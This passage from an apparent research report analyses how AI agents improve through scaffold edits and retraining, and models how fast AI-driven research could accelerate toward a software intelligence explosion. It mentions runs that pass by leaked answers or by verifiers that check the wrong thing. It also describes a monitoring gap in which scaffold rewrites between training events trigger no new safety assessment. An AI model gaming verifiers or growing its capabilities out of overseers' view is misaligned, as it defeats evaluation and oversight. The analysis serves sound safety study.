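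A deeper problem with the scale is that a scaffold's value depends on the model and the task, so no single multiplier describes it in every case. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffolds raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40 points on SWE-bench but by only about one point on Polyglot.

New models make some scaffolding unnecessary, such as an editing tool that only prevents mistakes they no longer make. A scaffold that was adequate for an older model can also hold back a new one. In the adapter, Astra scored between 98% and 100% at every reasoning effort setting from medium to maximum. Under the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum, so someone testing only that harness might have concluded that Astra needed more reasoning effort.

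## Training the model on what the scaffold achieved

Training can transfer a scaffold's gains to the model itself. If extra attempts, tools or checks let an agent solve tasks that the bare model usually fails, developers can train the model on those solutions. The model then needs less help with similar tasks, and the next search starts from a higher level of performance.

Suppose a model fixes a certain type of bug in 20% of its attempts. The coverage formula gives a 97% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and a perfect checker will find it. Training on the correct fixes might then raise the success rate of a single attempt to, say, 60%.

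For that type of bug, training mainly saves money, because 16 attempts were already nearly always enough. It helps more with harder jobs. If a job needs three such fixes and the checker can test only the finished job, the original model succeeds on 0.8% of attempts, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds only 12% of the time. The trained model, which gets each fix right 60% of the time, succeeds on 22% of attempts, and at least one of 16 succeeds 98% of the time. The agent can then collect training data on jobs it almost never finished before.

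### From Go to language models

In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this method expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. A slow search acts as the expert, and a fast neural network learns to imitate its moves. The improved network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used a similar loop to learn Go from only the rules. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Before each move, a search simulated 1,600 continuations, and training pushed the network's suggestions towards the moves the search selected.

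DeepMind measured the results in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's finished network scored 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, close to the 3,144 of the 2015 AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion. The network had learned much of the search's skill, but adding search still raised its score by over 2,000 points, to 5,185.

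Go suits the ratchet unusually well because its rules identify the winner without error and self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related method, amplification and distillation, for questions whose answers are hard to check. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to several copies of a model. Distillation then trains a new model to give the same answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. The first published experiments, in 2018, covered only simple algorithmic problems.

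STaR (2022) repeatedly has a language model write out its reasoning for a set of questions, then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, which provides training data on questions the model couldn't yet solve. On a set of commonsense questions, a model trained this way did about as well as one 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly. But STaR checks only the final answer, so it also trains the model on bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

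### Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold

*KARL* (2026), from the data and AI company Databricks, trains an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to answer questions by searching large document collections. Its scaffold has one search tool and a step in which the model summarises its history when the text gets too long. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model explores the documents and writes new questions with answers.
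2. The same model attempts each question eight times.
3. Software drops questions that the model always or never gets right, and another model removes ambiguous or wrongly answered ones.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the remaining attempts.

The updated model then writes and attempts the next set of questions, for up to three rounds. The training also rewards summaries that lead to correct answers, so the model gets better at summarizing, which many agents handle with a fixed prompt.

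Databricks then had the trained model answer each question several times in parallel, read its own answers and write a final one. According to Databricks, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the company's own set of benchmarks when it made three attempts, and matched Claude Opus 4.6 when it made ten. On one benchmark, 23.7% of the final answers were better than all five attempts they drew on. Those answers could be training data for another round, because they are better than anything the model produced in a single attempt.

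In *KARL*, the scaffold stays fixed while the model learns. *HarnessX* describes a problem with this, which it calls a training-signal ceiling. For example, if the scaffold never offers a certain tool, training can't teach the model to use it. *HarnessX* uses the term "scaffolding ceiling" for the matching limit on what scaffold edits can achieve when the model is frozen.

Other systems therefore change both the harness and the weights, as *SIA* does. *VACE* (2026) trains the model under the current harness, uses the logs to propose a revised harness, and tests the updated model with both versions on validation tasks. It keeps the revised harness only if it scores higher. *Co-Harness* (2026) improves the harness first, runs the model in it, and fine-tunes the model on the runs that pass the verifier. The paper reports that the updated model often needs less intervention from the harness.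 It also argues that a stronger model makes new kinds of mistakes, which the next round of harness edits can address.

### Copying another agent's successful runs

A developer could also train the model on a stronger agent's attempts instead of its own. This should be quicker, but *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that training a weaker model to copy an expert's whole runs can make it worse at using a harness that had evolved to suit it. Letting the weaker model run and having the expert correct it at the points it reached worked better. One likely reason is that an expert seldom makes the weaker model's mistakes, so the expert's runs contain few examples of how to recover from them.

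A distilled model can also generalize less well than one trained with reinforcement learning, even when its teacher started out as the same model. Databricks trained one expert for each of two kinds of search, then trained a single model on both experts' runs. That model did about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning on both kinds of search, but it did worse on other kinds.

A successful run can still be a bad training example. *CoTrace* (2026) cites a system whose designers warn that a run may go in circles and still succeed, or may succeed because the answer leaked or the verifier checked the wrong thing. *CoTrace* tested different ways of choosing runs for training, and training the model helped in only one of its two cases.

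### Tuning a harness to produce better training data

If a harness produces the training data, a team could tune it for the quality of that data. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, set out to do this. Their harness is a text added to the task prompt. It assigns roles to several agents, specifies what information they pass to each other, and sets the order of the work. Each round has three steps:

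1. The agent does the task with the current harness and produces a folder of code, results and a report.
2. A judge model compares this output with the previous round's and picks the better one.
3. Another model rewrites the harness, using the record of past comparisons but not the judge's criteria.

This method needs only one new run and one comparison per round, while methods that keep a population of harnesses run and compare many. Lee and colleagues tested it on 30 machine learning research tasks that a model wrote from job adverts in finance, robotics and drug research.

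After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum setting, and the run cost 7% less. An equally good agent would win at least that many about 5% of the time by chance, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also beat their own higher settings, so the improvement is probably real. With Opus 4.8, the run cost 60% less than Anthropic's built-in mode for coordinating several agents.

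These savings appear to cover only the final run. Each harness is for one task, so reaching the second revision takes two earlier runs of that task. The final comparisons used the same criteria as the judge that guided the rewrites, so the rewrites may have tailored the harness to that judge as well as improved its research.

The gains levelled off after two to four rounds. The harness text also changed little after the first revision. Similarity was 0.82 between the original and the first revision, and 0.97 to 0.99 between later versions. Even the improved Sonnet 4.6 agents didn't consistently match Opus 4.7, so Lee and colleagues see the method as complementing better models rather than replacing them.

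No model was trained on the resulting runs. A judge's preference for the finished report is only indirect evidence that the run that produced it would make good training data. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on runs from the original harness and one on runs from the improved harness, and compare them.

### Whether training extends a model's reach

Alternating between improving the scaffold and training the model on the results could keep producing gains for much longer if training lets the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before, rather than only making existing solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, both before and after training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition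 maths problems and held out another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much better with one attempt but slightly worse with 256, where it solved about 43 fewer of the held-out problems. The last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, so gains from changing the weights can level off too.

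Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and on coding and visual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some correct answers could be lucky guesses. But when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, they found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Guessing is also much less likely to work on coding problems, where an answer has to pass every test.

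With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. An agent improving itself has no stronger teacher, but its scaffold might partly serve as one. If a search tool or a series of checked steps produces solutions the bare model would almost never write, training on them may be closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning on the model's own guesses. Running Yue and colleagues' test before and after such training would help settle this.

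The simplest reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 paper which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the original model failed even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training could overtake the original.

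*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that the two sides tested different kinds of problems. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training had barely covered the task and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard maths and coding problems don't meet the first condition because the original training already included so many of them.

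Controlled studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions such as f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)). *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations, provided the model had mastered the component skills. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning didn't improve a model that had the component skills but had never seen an example of combining them. When the model's earlier training included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts.

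The conflict may come from how often a model combines the skills correctly by chance. In GRPO, an attempt's effect on the weights depends on its advantage over the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

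Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle by adding a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A little teaching can therefore help a model solve more problems, but these gains came with outside help and not from the model alone.

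Most recent evidence still suggests that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it to format its answers, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. These are easy problems, so few of them were likely to be beyond the original model.

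Training can matter a lot for the ratchet even if it only makes existing solutions more likely. In the example of the job with three fixes, the original model could make each fix some of the time, and training only made each one more reliable. As a result, the model went from almost never finishing the job to being able to finish it within 16 attempts.

### What can stop the ratchet

When a verifier accepts wrong answers, training on the accepted answers teaches the model to produce wrong ones. In the leap-day example, where the tests accepted 5% of wrong fixes, only 29% of the accepted fixes were right. A model that learned to imitate those accepted fixes perfectly would pass the tests every time but be right only 29% of the time. Further rounds with the same tests couldn't correct this, because every attempt would already pass. A developer can replace bad tests in an afternoon, but removing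 what the model has learned from them takes more training.

Training can also make the model's outputs less varied, which leaves the next search with fewer options. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks, and training raises this to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. The average success rate with one attempt per task rises from 10% to 54%, but with 64 attempts it falls from nearly 100% to 60%. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of loss across several benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the questions that models no longer solved in any attempt outnumbered those they solved for the first time, and their final answers became less varied. In Yue and colleagues' tests, making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss.

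The ratchet also needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, eight attempts have an 83% chance of including both successes and failures. If it solves the task 1% or 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so most of the computing power spent on the task is wasted. As the model improves, more of its old tasks become too easy. *KARL* deals with this by having each new version of the model write its own questions, but a model may not be able to write good questions about things it doesn't understand.

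Training costs money up front. If an attempt costs 10 cents, 16 attempts cost $1.50 more than one. A $3,000 training run that made one attempt as good as 16 would pay for itself after 2,000 tasks, so training makes sense only for common types of task. Finding suitable training problems can be expensive too. Cai and colleagues used up to 768 attempts per problem to measure its difficulty, and they measured it again in each round.

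A change to the scaffold can also undo the value of earlier training. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, by revising its scaffold and training its weights. They did both in 73 of 75 runs but submitted trained weights in only 54. In one case, weights trained under an earlier scaffold did worse than the original weights, but retraining after the scaffold changed raised the score to more than double the original. On short tasks with a clear structure, gains came alternately from scaffold edits and training, but on long coding tasks the agents rarely improved the model through training.

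## Whether gains without retraining can sustain acceleration

Gains can continue when a team trains a model on the results it achieved with its scaffold, because training changes the weights. If the weights never changed, an agent could speed up its own progress only by changing its scaffold. There is a four-step argument that such an agent would eventually stall.

1. No scaffold can take a given model past a certain limit.
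2. An improver that runs on that model faces the same limit, however often it rewrites itself.
3. So scaffold changes add only a limited amount to each model.
4. So progress can keep accelerating only if the weights change too.

Nobody has proved the claims about limits, and every step faces a serious objection.

### Objections to the argument for a stall

Several apparent limits of a model turned out to be limits of the search, as with the slow kernel in *SIA*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' comparison, in which only the frozen model stopped improving, is better evidence of a real limit. The limits on some gains can be calculated. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel that is 50% efficient can at most double in speed. Likewise, an edit that stops an agent from deleting its finished work can at most save all of that work. Each model probably has a limit on many tasks, but nobody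 knows how far above today's scores it is.

The improver may depend less on the model than the argument assumes. In *Hyperagents*, a rewritten improver did far better on an unfamiliar task with no change of model. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* cites a paper, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, in which stronger and weaker models differed by at most 3.1 points in how well they updated a harness, but differed much more in how much they benefited from the updated harness. Even a good improver may make changes that the model doing the tasks can't use. That may be why the better improver in *Hyperagents* hardly raised the final score, though the Hyperagents team suspects the fixed tasks and scoring.

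A limited gain could still be very large, and in Burtsev's model progress can accelerate for much of the way to a fixed limit. A major scientific advance could move that limit. So a limit rules out endless acceleration with one model, but not a few months of very fast progress.

A better scaffold makes an agent more useful, which brings in revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that loops of this kind could produce acceleration if they were strong enough. In their model, though, the money raises capability by paying for more training, more data or research into better training algorithms, all of which lead to new weights. A company that kept its model frozen could only buy more copies and more attempts, which would soon get very expensive because coverage rises so slowly with extra attempts.

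The argument is fairly convincing about the very long run, but it gives no dates. It also depends on the model staying frozen, but AI companies keep training new ones.

### A faster route to the next model

Scaffold gains could matter a great deal even if they always level off, because they can speed up the research that produces the next model. If a company needs 12 months of research per model and a better scaffold makes that research 1.5 times as fast, the next model takes 8 months.

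| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from scaffolds | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Research always 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Speed grows by half with each model | 8 months | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 19.3 |

If research is always 1.5 times as fast, the company gets 50% more models per year indefinitely, but the pace increases only once. For progress to accelerate, the multiplier has to grow from one generation to the next, and even that may not be enough. If each model takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, a multiplier that also grows 1.5 times each generation only keeps the interval at 8 months.

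A better scaffold may also leave the training run almost as long as before. If developing a model takes 12 months, including 3 for training, making the research 1.5 times as fast cuts the total to 9 months, and infinitely fast research cuts it to 3. The training run can also get slightly shorter, as when AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Burtsev finds a similar constraint. In his model, when research output is very high, an early gain multiplies by the reproduction number only once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and an 8-month cycle, the gain takes nearly 14 months to double. Scaffold edits take effect within hours or days, and this shorter delay makes amplification faster, but it can't start amplification if the reproduction number is below 1.

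Each new model may also make some further scaffold gains possible. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 40 points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it, and six recent frontier models all gained from rewriting their own harnesses. These results suggest that scaffolds can keep improving performance with each generation of models, but there is no evidence yet that the gains grow from one generation to the next.

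Weng's prediction that harnesses will help produce better models fits this picture. In a post announcing her essay, Weng (2026) adds that smarter models will keep harnesses simple, so scaffolds would contribute less over time. She is confident that the need to specify goals and context will remain. The newsletter Latent Space reports that many readers took her essay to shift the idea of recursive self-improvement from the weights to the harness, though her own post is more cautious.

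### Forethought's models of a software explosion

Forethought, a research organisation, has modelled what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research. It uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where better software alone makes progress keep accelerating. "Software" here includes training algorithms as well as prompts and tools.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after that point before reaching its limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. They describe their conclusion as an "intermediate view" between sceptics and people who expect extremely rapid progress, and warn that their results depend heavily on guesswork.

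Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, bears more directly on scaffolds. The simpler of its two calculations assumes that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If every improvement also requires a new training run, those runs must take half as long for the pace to double. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration still happens but takes about 20% longer.

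The other calculation is a spreadsheet model of the period after full automation. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite capability, though real systems would reach some limit before that.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 | 27 |
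| 3 | 5 months | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is much longer here because training runs start out long, whereas the simpler calculation assumes developers have been shortening them all along.

Forethought suggests that the version without retraining fits improvements in prompting and tool use, which take effect at once. The model assumes that these improvements never run out, which is the point in dispute, so it doesn't show that prompts and tools could produce an explosion in five months. If they could double an AI's productivity only three times, and it took three such doublings to double the pace of progress, progress would become twice as fast and then have to wait for a new model. The version without retraining also uses all its computing power for research, while the others use half for training, so part of its lead comes from having more computing power for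 research.

Forethought claims that retraining would slow an explosion without blocking it, which doesn't contradict the argument for a stall. But it leaves open the possibility of a very fast take-off without training from scratch, through improvements made after training, including scaffolds and fine-tuning.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research is already speeding itself up without growth in outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

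- The return to research is how fast training algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence about this.

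Each additional point therefore has to increase research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this measure switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. To meet the 15% threshold, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

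Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and people are only one input to research. For both reasons, the true figure is probably below 9%, though the researchers expect it to rise as models improve.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all of training grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With only that figure changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. The calculation is useful for organising the evidence, but it can't establish whether the feedback is above or below the threshold.

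The feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. AI probably helps most with the parts of research where results are easy to check. If training has two necessary parts that cost the same and AI improves only one, cutting that part's cost to a tenth lets the same budget do 1.8 times as much training, but making it free would only double the amount. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also name data as a possible bottleneck, but Forethought looked into this and was sceptical that any data bottleneck would be strong enough to stop an explosion from accelerating.

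### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI for research, but they measure different things.

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its production codebase as of May 2026. That share doesn't measure how much faster research went. Cunningham and colleagues report that each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more research either, because an AI can write a lot of code to get a small result.

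A more relevant test compared the research decisions of people and models. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making good individual decisions is only part of running a research project.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures input, and the share may have started out tiny. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, stayed near that level into July, and reached about $600 by late August. Willison, a programmer and blogger, guesses that the jump to $600 came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he's right, new weights caused the biggest increase, though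 a higher price per token could produce the same curve.

None of these figures measures acceleration in the models themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Even with that level of automation, Cunningham and colleagues point out, progress could slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

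### Agents that redesign training algorithms

Some of an agent's contributions to the next model will last longer than others. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that faster kernels eventually reach the limit of the hardware, while a better training algorithm improves every later training run. They tested whether current agents can produce such an algorithm.

The benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own method. Eight involve training, such as fine-tuning a coding model or removing unwanted knowledge from a model, and two combine or prune existing models without training. An agent gets four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite the method, guided by a test that takes little compute. The researchers then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the agent couldn't run. A useless model scores 0, the original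 method 0.1 and a perfect result 1.

Six systems, in 29 configurations, attempted every project. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original method. A company can test new methods and discard those that fail, so these failures matter less than their number suggests. The scale also makes gains look small, because a perfect score usually means solving every problem or predicting every word, which no method could achieve. For example, one agent cut a pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to 16.2, which counts as 30% of the way to a perfect score.

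More than half of the submissions that changed anything adjusted only settings such as the training budget. These averaged 0.126, while those that changed the learning method averaged 0.226. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. But effort may improve scores in other ways, so Chi and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that changing the learning method caused the better results.

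The benchmark shows that, given a few hours, agents can sometimes improve the methods used to train a model's weights. It doesn't test whether a model trained with an improved method becomes better at finding the next one, which acceleration would require.

### What share comes from scaffolds

Nobody yet knows what share of this research speed-up comes from scaffolds. The companies' figures cover a model and its tools together. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code, so the fourfold estimate includes whatever Claude Code has contributed since. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless attribute all of it to better models in their calculation. *AI4AI-Bench* also scores the model, the harness and the reasoning effort as one system.

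TechTalks' *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* describes a system that gained an average of 14.5% from harness changes and a further 4.7% from also training the model. That would attribute about three quarters of the gain in this experiment to the harness, but the harness changes came first and may have fixed problems that training could also have fixed.

In Ziems and colleagues' results, the prompts' share of the combined gain depends on whether prompts or training is counted first. It is 52% if prompts get credit for everything they achieved by themselves, but 31% if they get credit only for what they added beyond training alone. A share measured on one benchmark is also weak evidence about research speed, because a small gain in reliability might save weeks or nothing.

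### Safety assessments between training runs

A frozen model's gains can be dangerous even if they level off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already test models with strong scaffolds under their safety frameworks. But the companies schedule new assessments mainly around training events, such as the end of a post-training run or a jump in effective compute. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between assessments, no training event triggers a new one. The resulting change in capability could be large, as GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harnesses showed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recommend watching whether an agent is extending its own scaffold, for example by writing tools that it keeps. This would cause some false alarms, since a growing scaffold doesn't always bring growing gains. A company could limit the extra work by rerunning a fixed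 set of dangerous-capability tests after major scaffold changes as well as after training.
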